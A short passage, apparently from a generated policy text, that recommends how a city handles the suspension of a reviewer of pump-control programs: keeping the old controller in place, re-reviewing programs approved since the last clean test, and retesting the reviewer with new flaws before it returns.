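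The old controller should stay in place during a suspension. If programs could go ahead without review, the designer's company would gain by getting its reviewer suspended. The city should also send every program approved since the last clean test to another reviewer, starting with those already running pumps. Before the original reviewer returns, it should pass a test that uses new flaws, because its engineers will remember the old ones.
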